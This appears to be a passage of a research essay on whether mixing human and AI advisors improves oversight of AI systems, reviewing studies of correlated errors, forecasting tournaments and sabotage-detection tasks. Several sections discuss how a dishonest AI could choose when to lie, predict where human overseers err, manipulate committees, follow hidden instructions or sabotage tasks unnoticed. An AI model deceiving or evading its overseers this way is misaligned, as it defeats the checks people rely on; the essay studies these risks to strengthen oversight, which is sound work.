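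*Beyond AI advice* also reports how the tree performed when the AI was wrong, which matters more for safety than the average. In those cases, the tree did about 12 points worse than people with AI advice and 17 points worse than people with no AI. The tiebreaker rejected a wrong AI answer only 47% of the time, whereas people who had first reached the right answer themselves kept it 80% of the time after seeing wrong advice. The tree still did better on average because the AI was right in 77% of cases, but a safeguard against shared corruption has to work when the AI is wrong.

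The same vote would be a poor defence against a dishonest AI. If two humans are each right 70% of the time, independently, they both oppose a lie only 49% of the time, so 51% of lies get through. A single human with a veto would let through 30%. Rules that make good use of an honest AI's greater accuracy also give a dishonest one more power. The first objection is therefore right about average accuracy, but a developer might reasonably accept a less accurate pool to protect against a rare and much worse failure. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly allow that people may be worth including in high-stakes work if they prevent rare but very serious errors.

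### Predicting the committee instead of convening it

Another objection is that human judgment matters, but that using it doesn't require consulting actual humans. In a December 2024 blog post, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues presented their case for combining human and AI oversight and argued that humans are by definition more accurate than AI about human values. Charlie Steiner replied in the comments that this is a convenient assumption for easy questions but fails on hard ones. People answer differently in different contexts, and someone who gives one answer may, when asked to reflect on it, prefer the verdict of some other process, perhaps even an AI.

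Sophie Bridgers, answering for the team, distinguished two kinds of accuracy. People can be wrong about their own values when they are hurried, poorly informed or badly questioned. But if no human would endorse an action even under the best conditions, it does not align with human values, whatever an AI concludes. She conceded that "accuracy" was perhaps a misleading word and said her point was that humans are the source of information about human values. Her example was a constitution for an AI. Carefully chosen people would deliberate over a series of questions, the AI would draft rules from their answers and show what the rules imply in particular cases, and the people would criticise the draft. The AI could challenge criticisms that contradicted each other.

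Steiner accepted that humans are the source but not that researchers should try to make them more accurate. People are inconsistent even in neutral settings, he argued, and their conclusions depend on what they have read and how an argument is framed. He would rather have an AI learn an account of human values that allows for this inconsistency. He also argued that a committee reviewing an AI's proposal is a physical system, so an AI that is good at predicting physical systems could predict the committee's response and use it as feedback. The committee would not need to meet if the prediction were accurate. Steiner added that a real committee is easier to manipulate than one that exists only within the AI's decision-making.

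Bridgers asked how anyone would know the predictions were accurate, since finding out would take some form of human input. She agreed that people could do less once the AI had passed such a test, but she expected some checking to continue because values change and systems drift. She also warned that an AI able to predict human preferences perfectly could still learn to deceive, and might behave differently once it was in use. She noted that her team's argument was mainly about training, evaluation and monitoring, and less about real-time decisions.

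Steiner's argument is strongest on competence. If an AI can predict what a committee would decide after a month of study, its prediction may well be a better guide than what a tired committee decides in an afternoon. The argument is much weaker on honesty, because an AI may predict the committee's decision correctly and still report something else, or ignore the prediction when it acts. A simulated committee is also not a separate advisor, since the fault that corrupts the AI could corrupt its prediction too. In the example of the ten AI advisors and the human, replacing the human with the AIs' prediction of that human would therefore put the chance of joint failure back at 5%.

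His point about manipulation is partly right, because nobody can bribe or threaten a simulated committee. But persuasion is still possible. An AI that searches for proposals its simulated committee will approve may find one that exploits the committee's weaknesses, just as a model in training finds the weaknesses of its raters.

Bridgers's definition gives humans authority over what people want, but that authority doesn't help them judge whether code contains a back door, and it doesn't make them honest. A bribed committee member is still a source of information about human values, but a corrupt one, and a deceived committee may sincerely endorse something it would reject if it knew the facts. Her definition excludes both cases by requiring that people judge under the best circumstances, but someone still has to make sure that they do.

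Both could probably accept spot checks, in which a real committee decides a random sample of questions and somebody compares its verdicts with the predictions. If 300 checks turn up no discrepancy, the developer can be about 95% confident that the predictions are wrong less than 1% of the time. That is good evidence about honest mistakes, but if a dishonest AI misreports one decision in 10,000, 300 checks have only a 3% chance of including a misreported decision. Real people would therefore need to decide the most dangerous cases every time, which brings back a small committee that an AI would have good reason to manipulate.

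### Other developers' models and mechanical proof

Some critics agree that a pool of advisors needs diversity but would get it by using different AI systems. Models from different developers have different weights and fine-tuning, and an employee who tampers with one company's model usually can't reach another's. AI advisors also work quickly and cheaply, and they can improve along with the system under review, which humans mostly can't.

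In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT models to screen papers, decide which to include and extract the numbers, then had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 check a random sample of 30 papers at each step. Claude agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the inclusion decisions, and it found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size. The researchers nevertheless caution that models from different families may make similar errors, and that agreement between them doesn't establish accuracy against an independent standard. They also checked samples themselves, but describe those checks as small.

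Adding a second developer's model therefore protects well against a fault confined to one company, but less well against weaknesses that the companies' models share, such as the tendency to follow hidden instructions, which ICML's organisers found in most of the leading models. The figures already mentioned suggest that the models' ordinary errors also overlap considerably.

Mechanical checking can verify some claims without relying on the honesty of whoever makes them. Such a claim can be given a formal proof, in which every step follows a fixed rule, and a small program called a proof checker can confirm each step. The proof's author cannot persuade or bribe the program, so a valid proof from a malicious AI is as good as one from an honest mathematician. For claims of this kind, checking a proof is more reliable than asking ten advisors for their opinion.

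The difficulty is deciding what to prove. Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts a list of numbers and asks an AI for a proof that the output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this requirement, because the developer forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. The proof checker cannot detect that omission. The gap is easy for a person to spot in a sorting program, but nobody knows how to write a formal statement that covers everything people mean by a requirement such as "this agent will not harm its users".

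Proof therefore changes what advisors do, but they are still needed. They read the statement of what the code must do, which is usually much shorter than the code itself. A mixed pool could work well there, since a person can reasonably study one page and ask whether it covers what matters. But many decisions that agents make, such as whether to send a particular email, involve nothing that can be proved, and for those the developer still depends on judgment.

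### Counting safeguards without a theory

The broadest criticism comes from the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, who objects to any plan in which one powerful AI keeps another in check, whether by overseeing it, debating it or helping to design it. He calls these plans "Godzilla strategies" and compares them to asking Godzilla to protect Tokyo from Mega-Godzilla. In his analogy, the mayor should refuse even if the city's researchers have an answer to every problem the mayor can think of.

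He argues that such plans are brittle. Something unforeseen will go wrong, and the people in charge will be unable to recover, because they turned to AI for problems they couldn't detect themselves. If the overseeing AI misses something, no one else will notice. He thinks discussing particular ways the plan could fail makes matters worse, because it suggests that the plan would be safe once someone had fixed them.

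Wentworth criticizes using AI to oversee AI, and an advocate of mixing might take his argument as a reason to add a human. The human would help if the overseeing AI missed something that people can see. But where people can't detect the problem, the human would just be another member approving the plan, which would make the pool look safer than it is.

Commenters objected that engineers routinely build reliable systems out of unreliable parts. Data centres keep several copies of each file because disks fail, and error-correcting codes repair damaged messages. One commenter argued that, as a matter of simple mathematics, adding safeguards makes it less likely that all of them fail together, as long as their failures are not perfectly correlated. A new safeguard's failure rate may be hard to estimate, but it is easier to say what the safeguard might catch that the others would miss.

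The mathematics is right, and Dung and Mai base their case for layered protection on the same condition. A human who catches even one in ten of the failures that every AI advisor misses reduces the risk by a tenth.

Wentworth answered that this holds only if the new safeguard cannot itself increase the chance of failure. A human advisor can increase it. Suppose a human reviewer halves the chance of disaster on each dangerous task from 5% to 2.5%, and the developer feels safe enough to assign three times as many such tasks. The expected number of disasters then rises by half. The argument also assumes that a bad action must get past every safeguard, so it fails if the human can overrule a sound AI and let the action through.

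Others in the discussion questioned the comparison with disks and messages. Disks fail more or less at random, and engineers have a well-developed theory of how many errors a given code can detect or correct. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI systems, least of all for one that can choose when to fail. The commenters are right that another safeguard usually helps, but nobody can yet say how much, as Wentworth points out. His alternative is to understand AI systems well enough that safety doesn't depend on their checking one another, and he thinks the extra overseer would add little once researchers had that understanding. He may be right, but developers have to decide whether an agent may act before that understanding exists.

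One commenter defended rival AI systems on different grounds. Customers benefit when companies compete for their business, and voters benefit when politicians compete for their support, even though the companies and politicians know more. Humans might similarly reward whichever AI exposes the other's faults. The reply was that humans, like Tokyo's residents in a monster film, have little to offer either side. Competition helps the weaker party only if its choice matters to the competitors and it can sometimes tell which of them is serving it better.

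### Four questions of fact

Much of the disagreement depends on questions that researchers can investigate. The first is how much human and AI errors overlap. If they overlap as much as the errors of two AI systems do, a model from another developer can replace the human at lower cost. The second is what humans can still judge once AI systems surpass them, since people who do no better than chance make a vote less accurate and wouldn't notice if one AI system were overpowering the others. The third is whether human judgment stays independent of AI, because the gains from combining judgments depend on that independence. Finally, even a pool that contains a sound advisor needs a way to decide whom to believe when its members disagree.

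## Do human and AI errors overlap less than the errors of two AI systems?

Human and AI errors overlap less than the errors of two AI systems, but the difference is modest. Humans and AI systems still fail together much more often than independent advisors would.

Researchers measure overlap in two ways. Some use the error correlation φ, which measures whether two advisors tend to get the same questions wrong, whatever wrong answers they give. Others count how often the advisors gave the same wrong answer on the questions they both got wrong. Matching wrong answers are harder to notice, because different answers show that at least one advisor is mistaken.

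### How alike AI systems' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice exam questions. The data come from two public leaderboards, one run by the company Hugging Face (349 models and 12,032 questions) and one run by Stanford University, called Helm (71 models and 14,042 questions). When two models both answered a Helm question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would produce a match a third of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% expected by chance.

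Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so two people would probably also agree more often than chance predicts. Kim and colleagues found that AI errors overlap a good deal, but they did not test people on these questions, so their figures don't show that AI errors overlap more with each other than with human errors.

Models from the same company, or with the same base architecture, had more errors in common. But models from different companies can also make the same errors. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. A developer who paired these two for safety and compared their answers would almost never notice when both were wrong.

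More accurate models also had more errors in common, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and architecture. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction matters because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by both being right. Their measure is

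κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option, calculated from the probabilities each assigns to the options. Chance agreement is the same probability for two independent models of the same accuracy. A κ of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would, and a κ of 1 means that they always agree.

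Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its own group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Models gave only slightly more similar answers to harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend. Goel and colleagues worry that developers will rely more on AI overseers as mistakes become harder for people to find, and that by then the overseers may all be missing the same mistakes.

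Shared errors also distort the marks AI systems give each other. When a model marks answers without an answer key, it tends to accept wrong answers it would also have given. In one of Goel and colleagues' tests, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model from Meta 67% of the time. When multiple-choice versions of the questions were scored against a key, the small Qwen model got 41% and the Llama model 51%. Across nine judges, models that resembled the judge received higher marks even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

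Most of the models in these two studies date from 2024 or earlier, but a more recent result is consistent with theirs. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) reports that every model it tested failed on 282 of the same 4,264 questions. Independent errors would have produced about 45 such questions.

Forecasting seems to offer a direct comparison between AI systems and people. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to estimate the probability of 568 events with known outcomes, taken from the forecasting website Metaculus. The average error correlation between the models was 0.77 and barely changed when Spiro left out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. For human forecasters, Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3.

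The gap is weak evidence despite its apparent size. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Every forecaster faces the same outcome, so a surprising event pushes all their errors in the same direction. If two people independently wrote down random numbers between 0 and 1, and half of the events happened, the correlation between their errors would be 0.75, almost as high as the models'. The human range also can't serve as a baseline, because it comes from research published in 2014, before any of these questions existed. A fair test would calculate the same correlation for people and models on the same questions.

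### Human committees and two models on the same questions

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, an October 2026 study led by Jain's nonprofit, Sampura Research, does put the same questions to people and models. It uses 3,957 questions from eight datasets, chosen to resemble the work of overseeing AI. Some ask whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it, or whether an AI assistant's last message was deceptive. Others ask for facts, or ask whether several statements about a country's customs are true.

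The researchers recruited 416 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and offered them $15 for a session of about an hour. The AI models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Three people answered each question separately, and the most common answer became the committee's. Some people answered with AI help, which made their errors overlap more with the models', but the comparison with a second AI system uses only unaided answers.

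The committees were right on 62.5% of questions and Sonnet on 65.3%. Only the committee was right on 12.7% (the opportunity), and only Sonnet was right on 15.5% (the risk). Both were wrong on 22%, compared with about 13% if their errors had been independent. The results for Gemini were similar, with an opportunity of 13.2% and a risk of 14.2%.

The comparison with a second model uses the 3,163 questions the researchers held out for testing. The last two columns of the table follow from the accuracy figures in the Sampura study.

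| Pair of advisors | Error correlation φ | Oracle accuracy | Both fail | Both would fail if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet and Gemini | 0.60 | 74.9% | 25.1% | 11.6% |
| Gemini and human committee | 0.41 | 78.1% | 21.9% | 12.4% |
| Sonnet and human committee | 0.41 | 79.1% | 20.9% | 11.7% |

Replacing the second model with a human committee lowers the rate at which both advisors are wrong by only three to four percentage points. When Sonnet is wrong, Gemini is also wrong 76% of the time and the committee 63% of the time. An advisor of similar accuracy whose errors were independent of Sonnet's would be wrong only 35% of the time, so the committee's rate is a little under a third of the way from Gemini's rate to the independent advisor's.

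These figures partly support the critics who would rather add another developer's model. Sonnet alone fails on 33% of the held-out questions. Adding Gemini lowers that by 7.9 percentage points and adding the committee lowers it by 12.1, so the second model provides about two thirds of the committee's benefit, presumably for far less than paying three people. But a developer can use both, and on each of the eight datasets the committees correctly answered some questions that both models missed.

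These are potential gains, and the routing methods that the Sampura researchers tested captured very little of them.

### Where the human corrections came from

The averages combine different kinds of correction, some of which matter much more for safety than others. Humans contributed most clearly on the household robot tasks. Where the task spelled out the objects and actions, the committees correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet would have accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that the committees would have accepted. The committees also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet correctly accepted. Their advantage over Gemini on unsafe tasks was smaller, at 20 to 8.

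In another set of questions, an AI trading agent receives an insider tip and then reports to its manager, and the judge must decide whether the report is deceptive. The humans were useful mainly for preventing false alarms. Sonnet wrongly accused the agent of deception in 31 cases that the committees got right, while the committees wrongly accused it in two that Sonnet got right. Sonnet also caught four deceptive reports that the committees missed, but the committees caught none that Sonnet missed, so adding humans would not have helped a developer catch more dishonest agents on these questions.

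A third group of corrections may have little to do with human judgment. The questions about customs come from CulturalBench, which asks whether each proposed answer is true or false. More than one answer may be true, but in 93% of the questions exactly one is. In disagreements where Sonnet marked several answers as true, the committee was right 96 times and Sonnet 23 times. Where Sonnet marked only one, Sonnet was right 133 times and the committee 20 times. The humans' advantage therefore depended largely on Sonnet's tendency to mark several answers as true, which one extra line of instructions might have corrected.

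Those 96 questions make up about a fifth of the human corrections to Sonnet in the study. For Gemini, the figure is 187 questions, or over a third. Both models had the same tendency, which may also have raised the correlation between them. Better instructions might therefore shrink both the human contribution and the gap between 0.41 and 0.60, though nobody has measured by how much.

### Who took part and which questions counted

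The choice of questions makes the human contribution look larger than it would be across all the work that AI systems do. The Sampura researchers reviewed more than forty possible datasets and kept only those on which a screening model scored below 70%. This was reasonable, because a test that a model has nearly mastered shows little about who could correct it. But one excluded test involves finding hidden backdoors in computer code, and the model got 95.8% right, so humans could have corrected at most the remaining 4.2%. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, which covered a different mix of tasks, the opportunity for human correction was 8.9%.

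The choice of people probably has the opposite effect. Prolific's raters are not specialists in security, law or medicine, and experts would presumably have corrected more of the models' errors. But the raters worked in committees, which did much better than individuals on some tasks, averaging 71.0% on the held-out CulturalBench questions compared with 60.2% for individuals. A developer who can afford only one ordinary rater for each decision should not expect the committee's results.

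Some raters may also have consulted an AI system. The instructions for the robot tasks prohibited outside help, but other instructions that the researchers later inspected did not say whether raters could search the web. Nobody knows how many did. If some raters pasted the questions into a chatbot, the correlation of 0.41 overstates how much unaided human errors overlap with AI errors.

Mistakes in the answer key would raise every correlation. When the key is wrong, advisors who answer correctly count as failing, so several good advisors will seem to fail together. The researchers required at least 90% of a dataset's labels to be correct, which still allows up to 10% to be wrong, a large share compared with a joint failure rate of 21% to 25%. They mention one robot task, slicing a potato without guidance, where the official answer is to refuse but a reasonable person might disagree.

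The study also tested only two models, and neither was its developer's strongest. If the trend Kim and Goel found continues, two stronger models would share more errors, and a human would be more valuable as an alternative to the second model.

### Physicians and language models

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) reports a test with qualified people, and is the study behind the Max Planck Society's claim that mixed groups diagnose best. The researchers used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise on descriptions of patients. Physicians, from trainees to senior doctors, had submitted 40,762 responses, each containing one diagnosis or a ranked list. The researchers asked each of five language models for its five most probable diagnoses in each case.

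Doctors often use several names for one disease, so the researchers used software to translate every answer into a standard medical vocabulary. They then combined the lists by weighted vote. An advisor's top diagnosis received one point, its second received half a point, its third received a third of a point, and so on. The researchers multiplied these points by a weight based on accuracy on a separate set of cases. Each model had its own weight, and all physicians shared one.

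Four of the five models beat the average physician, and the five together outperformed 85% of physicians. Adding a single physician still improved every model, as well as the group of five. The weakest model gained the most and the strongest gained the least. Adding either of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician.

A less accurate physician can improve a more accurate model because physicians identified some of the diagnoses the models missed. Depending on the model, the correct diagnosis was absent from its list in 34% to 54% of cases. In those cases, a single physician included it 30% to 38% of the time, most often in first place, and a group of five physicians included it 55% to 65% of the time. The models identified a smaller share of the diagnoses the groups missed. Groups of five missed the correct diagnosis in 22% of cases, and a model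 included it in only 17% to 32% of those.

The physicians' and models' errors were not independent either. A single physician missed the correct diagnosis in 49% of all cases, but in 62% to 70% of the cases that a model missed. Some cases were evidently hard for both.

Physicians and models differed most in the wrong answers they gave. When both advisors were wrong, two models put the same disease first much more often than a physician and a model did. This difference helps a vote because the vocabulary contains more than 83,000 disorders. Mistaken advisors scatter their votes over many of them, so even a few correct votes can win. When an agent asks permission to act, its advisors can only approve or refuse, so those who are wrong all give the same answer. The size of the benefit in diagnosis is therefore a poor guide to the benefit in approving actions.

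The study also used old models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, Mistral Large and Llama 2). The researchers had posted a first version, *Human-AI collectives produce the most accurate differential diagnoses* (2024), by June 2024. Since the best model gained least from a physician's help, today's models would probably gain even less. The choice of cases may exaggerate the benefit too, because the platform's editors favour instructive cases and may leave out both routine and extremely difficult ones. Zöller and colleagues regard the improvement they found as a likely upper limit on what hospitals could expect.

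### Errors that humans and AI share

Human and AI errors overlap partly because some questions are harder than others. *HUME* (2025) compared people with nine language models on 19 combinations of task and language, and the tasks that people found hard tended to be hard for the models too (a rank correlation of 0.52). Eckhardt and Lee described the same effect for computer programs.

People and models can also make similar reasoning errors. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied wrong answers to the ARC visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, the researchers had a language model make small edits to a program that solves the puzzle correctly. They kept an edited program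 only if it produced exactly that wrong answer.

The method found such a program for about half of the wrong answers, both human and machine. Many of these programs followed a simpler rule than the correct one, or a rule that fitted only some of the examples. In one puzzle the right rule was to pick the least common object, but some people picked the rightmost one, which worked for the first two examples and failed on the third. Models took similar shortcuts. This doesn't show that people and models fail on the same puzzles, since two advisors can both oversimplify but do so on different puzzles.

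In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios to complete and compared their performance question by question. In one scenario, the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. It gets colder, because it isn't on the stove, but both people and models often answered wrongly. When the researchers later repeated questions that a second group of people had got wrong, people in that group tended to make the same mistakes again and even defended them, so carelessness doesn't explain the human errors.

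The resemblance was weaker for the best models. People were right 71% of the time. Gemma 4 12B, a small Google model, was right 61% of the time and found the same categories hard as people did, with a correlation of 0.89. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 were right 87% and 90% of the time, but their answers followed the human pattern less closely. If this holds more widely, human and AI errors will become less alike as models improve, while the errors of different models become more alike. Both trends would make human advisors more unusual. But an unusual advisor helps only when it is right, and the people in this experiment were right much less often than the strongest models.

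Models may also have learned particular biases from human writing. In Spiro's data, people forecasting technology events before the release of ChatGPT overestimated their likelihood by 25 percentage points on average, and so did the models. Across five topics, the correlation between human and AI bias was 0.87 (p = 0.053). Spiro concludes that the models inherited the biases from their training data, which is plausible, but five topics are too few to establish it. People and models also forecast many of the same events, so a run of surprising outcomes would have made both look biased in the same way.

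Deceptive presentation can mislead both kinds of advisor. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which fake references and elaborate formatting swayed both human and AI judges. Human raters who look up every citation, like the one imagined earlier, may therefore be rarer than the case for mixing assumes.

However, humans and AI judges don't share every weakness. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) notes that both are vulnerable to appeals to authority, but only AI judges mark down answers that express uncertainty. A model trained only on AI ratings might learn to sound certain when it shouldn't, and adding human ratings could reduce that risk.

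### From honest mistakes to deliberate corruption

As far as anyone knows, all the advisors in these studies were trying to answer correctly. What their errors imply about dishonest advisors depends on how a dishonest advisor would choose its lies.

Suppose Claude Sonnet lied only on questions it could answer correctly. On the held-out Sampura questions that Sonnet got right, the committees were right about 78% of the time, compared with 65% overall, because questions that are easy for the model tend to be easy for people. If the lies were spread at random among those questions, an unaided committee would contradict about 78% of them, which is better protection than the committees' overall accuracy suggests. The protection disappears if the model can predict where the humans will go wrong, as in the earlier example of a dishonest AI.

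The Sampura study gives a rough idea of how hard that prediction is. It trained a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to predict whether a person would answer a question correctly. Given one question that people got right and one that they got wrong, the model could tell which was which about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A stronger model with more examples of human answers could probably do better. It could also use its own uncertainty as a guide, since questions that are hard for models tend to be hard for people.

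Error correlation is an equally poor measure of how far a single fault or attack would spread. Much of the overlap between humans and models probably comes from questions that are difficult for both, and a training fault can't spread from an AI system to a person through shared difficulty. The correlation of 0.41 may therefore overstate how often one cause would corrupt both. The correlation of 0.60 between two AI systems may be too low. The hidden instructions that ICML's organisers tested worked on most of the leading models, and whether they worked did not depend on how often those models otherwise made the same mistakes.

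Two of the Sampura datasets are more relevant to corruption because they ask advisors to detect another AI system's misconduct. On Liar's Bench, which asks whether an AI system's message is deceptive, the committees were right on 46.9% of the held-out questions and Sonnet on 46.6%, both slightly worse than chance. They were both wrong on the same 38.5% of the questions, compared with 28% if their errors had been independent, so pairing them gave limited protection against lies.

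The SHADE-Arena task was to judge whether an AI agent had behaved suspiciously while carrying out a long task. The committees were right about 61% of the time and Sonnet 69%. Both were wrong on 15% of the transcripts, a little above the 12% expected if their errors were independent. With only 106 transcripts, the difference between the datasets could partly be luck. The researchers also found a transcript whose label seemed to record whether the agent's hidden task had succeeded rather than whether its behaviour was suspicious. Even so, this is the study's most encouraging result for mixing human and AI advisors, because the humans and the model seem to have noticed different signs of sabotage.

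## What humans can still judge when AI systems are more capable

People can improve an AI system's accuracy only by correcting its errors, so the improvement cannot exceed the AI's error rate. If an AI is right 99% of the time, even a flawless human can raise accuracy by at most one percentage point, whatever rule the developer uses to combine their answers.

Real people achieve less than that. If the AI is right 99% of the time, someone who is right 70% of the time, independently of the AI, would correct it on 0.7% of questions and wrongly contradict it on 29.7%. The human would improve average accuracy only if the decision-maker were 42 times as likely to side with the human when the human is right as when the human is wrong. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, four times is enough.

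However, average accuracy counts every mistake equally, and a corrupt AI may need only one to do serious harm. Suppose an AI rules on 10,000 payments a year and gets 100 wrong. Ninety-nine of these cost $100 each, and the other is a $10 million theft that the AI approved on purpose. A human who catches only the theft raises accuracy by 0.01 percentage points but prevents 99.9% of the loss.

The ceiling is therefore a weak argument against using humans to prevent rare disasters. But the example assumes that the human recognises the theft. People's average accuracy is a poor guide to whether they would, because a corrupt AI chooses when to lie. Even if humans remain the final judges of what people want, as Bridgers argues, a developer still needs to know which factual questions humans can judge.

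### Ordinary people against GPT-5-mini

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* covers an unusually wide range of such questions. The researchers collected 1,886 items from nine existing sources, looking for tasks on which AI clearly outperforms laypeople. GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, answered each item 20 times, and the researchers took its most common answer. The human answers came from 420 people on Prolific who had experience evaluating AI models. At least three people answered each item without seeing GPT-5-mini's answer, and the researchers took the majority answer. Participants could search the web and consult other AI tools as long as they did not rely on AI entirely, so their scores may overstate what people can do unaided.

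The table shows the results on the items that the researchers held out for testing.

| Source | Task | Human majority | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | Short factual questions | 81.7% | 98.3% |
| FACTS Search | Facts that take a web search to find | 69.4% | 86.7% |
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts | 61.1% | 80.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 44.3% | 68.2% |
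| BIG-Bench | Mixed reasoning puzzles | 29.7% | 61.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level academic questions | 12.5% | 19.3% |
| Hidden Agenda | Spotting an AI tutor that manipulates its user | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| Web of Lies | Spotting an AI assistant that defends false answers | 73.3% | 81.7% |
| SHADE-Arena | Spotting an AI agent that secretly sabotages its task | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| All except SimpleQA | | 49.9% | 68.9% |

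SimpleQA shows the ceiling in practice. Anyone could add at most 1.7 points to GPT-5-mini's accuracy there, so the researchers dropped SimpleQA from their later analysis. On the other 952 items, the model was wrong 31.1% of the time. Human majorities were right on half of all these items but on just 29% of those the model got wrong. The opportunity, meaning the share of items where the model was wrong and the human majority was right, was therefore only 8.9%. The risk, meaning the share where the model was right and the majority was wrong, was 27.9%, about three times as large.

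People trailed far behind on the graduate-level science questions. The raters scored 44.3%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so web searches seem to have helped them only partly. The paper acknowledges that specialists might have got very different results, but specialists are scarce, and the ceiling applies to them too. OpenAI has also released much stronger models since GPT-5-mini, which will have left fewer errors to correct.

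Hidden Agenda is the only task on which people outperformed the model, and only by one conversation in sixty. In each deceptive conversation, an AI tutor had secret instructions to make the user do something unsafe, such as click a suspicious link, run obscure code or find a researcher's email address. The humans and the model made almost entirely different mistakes. People recognised social manipulation that the model missed, such as a tutor steering the conversation towards the email address, while the model recognised technical threats such as disguised links. Someone who knew which of them to believe when they disagreed would have caught nearly all the deception.

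The human raters' score is more impressive than it looks, because the researchers counted a conversation as deceptive only if the user had done what the tutor secretly wanted. The raters therefore noticed manipulation that had already worked on somebody. An onlooker told to watch for suspicious behaviour seems better placed to notice manipulation than its target, which is a good reason to assign oversight to someone other than the person the AI is helping. However, the honest conversations may have been too easy to recognise. To make them, the researchers cut real conversations short before any deception began and had another model, GPT-4o-mini, write the rest, so raters could have picked up on a difference in style.

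People did much worse on SHADE-Arena. About two thirds of the transcripts contained successful sabotage, so someone who called every transcript suspicious would probably have beaten both the raters and the model. In the Sampura study, which also used 106 SHADE-Arena transcripts, human committees were right about 61% of the time. Both groups of raters came from Prolific, and with a gap that large between them, neither figure reliably shows what people can do. The raters tended to notice sabotage that looked like everyday fraud. They tended to miss sabotage inside routine operations, such as a payment of the wrong amount, and a competent saboteur would presumably choose that kind.

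### How professional forecasters lost their lead

Forecasting shows how quickly a human advantage can disappear. Metaculus runs tournaments that compare a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of ten AI bots, chosen for their results on a separate set of questions. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are those the teams gave to what actually happened. A score of −20 means that where the professionals gave the outcome 60%, the bots typically gave it 49%.

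According to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the professionals led the bots by 11.3 points per question when the series began in the third quarter of 2024, 8.9 in the fourth quarter, 17.7 in early 2025 and 20.0 in spring 2025. Their lead then fell to 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer. The summer lead is well within the range of luck (p = 0.935) and corresponds to the bots giving 59.8% where the professionals gave 60%. Anyone who checked in mid-2025 whether people were still better would have found their lead as large as ever, only a year before it disappeared.

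The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) similarly reports that several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. This comparison is less direct because the institute last collected human forecasts in 2024 and has extrapolated from them since.

Human forecasters can still be useful when bots are equally good overall. Suppose the professionals give the actual outcome 80% and the bots give it 40%. Under a logarithmic score, the average of their scores is the score of a 57% forecast, but the average of their forecasts is 60%, which scores better. The same holds whenever the two teams disagree, so if they are equally good overall, averaging their forecasts beats both. There is some sign that they disagree in useful ways. Metaculus found that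 in spring 2026 the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, while the bots often won by larger margins on the rest. If the bots pull far ahead, though, the average will score worse than the bots' forecasts alone.

Experiments with real mixtures fit this reasoning. *ForecastGym* (2026) measured forecasts by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where lower is better. The best single model scored 0.217. Averaging four models' forecasts equally with the price on a prediction market, where people bet on events, lowered the score to 0.189, and giving the market 80% of the weight lowered it to 0.179. Human forecasts improved the AI forecasts a great deal, but adding the models' forecasts did not improve on the market alone, which scored 0.176.

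*AIA Forecaster* (2025) found a different result with a more specialised AI system. On one benchmark, adding market prices made the AI's forecasts slightly worse. On a harder benchmark, where market prices were more accurate than the AI, the best mixture gave the AI about a third of the weight and was more accurate than either alone.

Market prices are a demanding standard for AI forecasts because they combine the knowledge of many people who react to one another and to the news. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports that averaged AI forecasts had about twice the market's Brier score (lower is better), but adds that they can match a panel of people who each answer once. Market traders may also use AI, so the price isn't purely human judgment. Individuals have much less to offer than a market. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), people and models predicted which of 30 Kickstarter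 crowdfunding projects would raise more money. The models ordered about 79% of pairs correctly and the best human 60%, and simply combining human and AI predictions did not improve on the best model.

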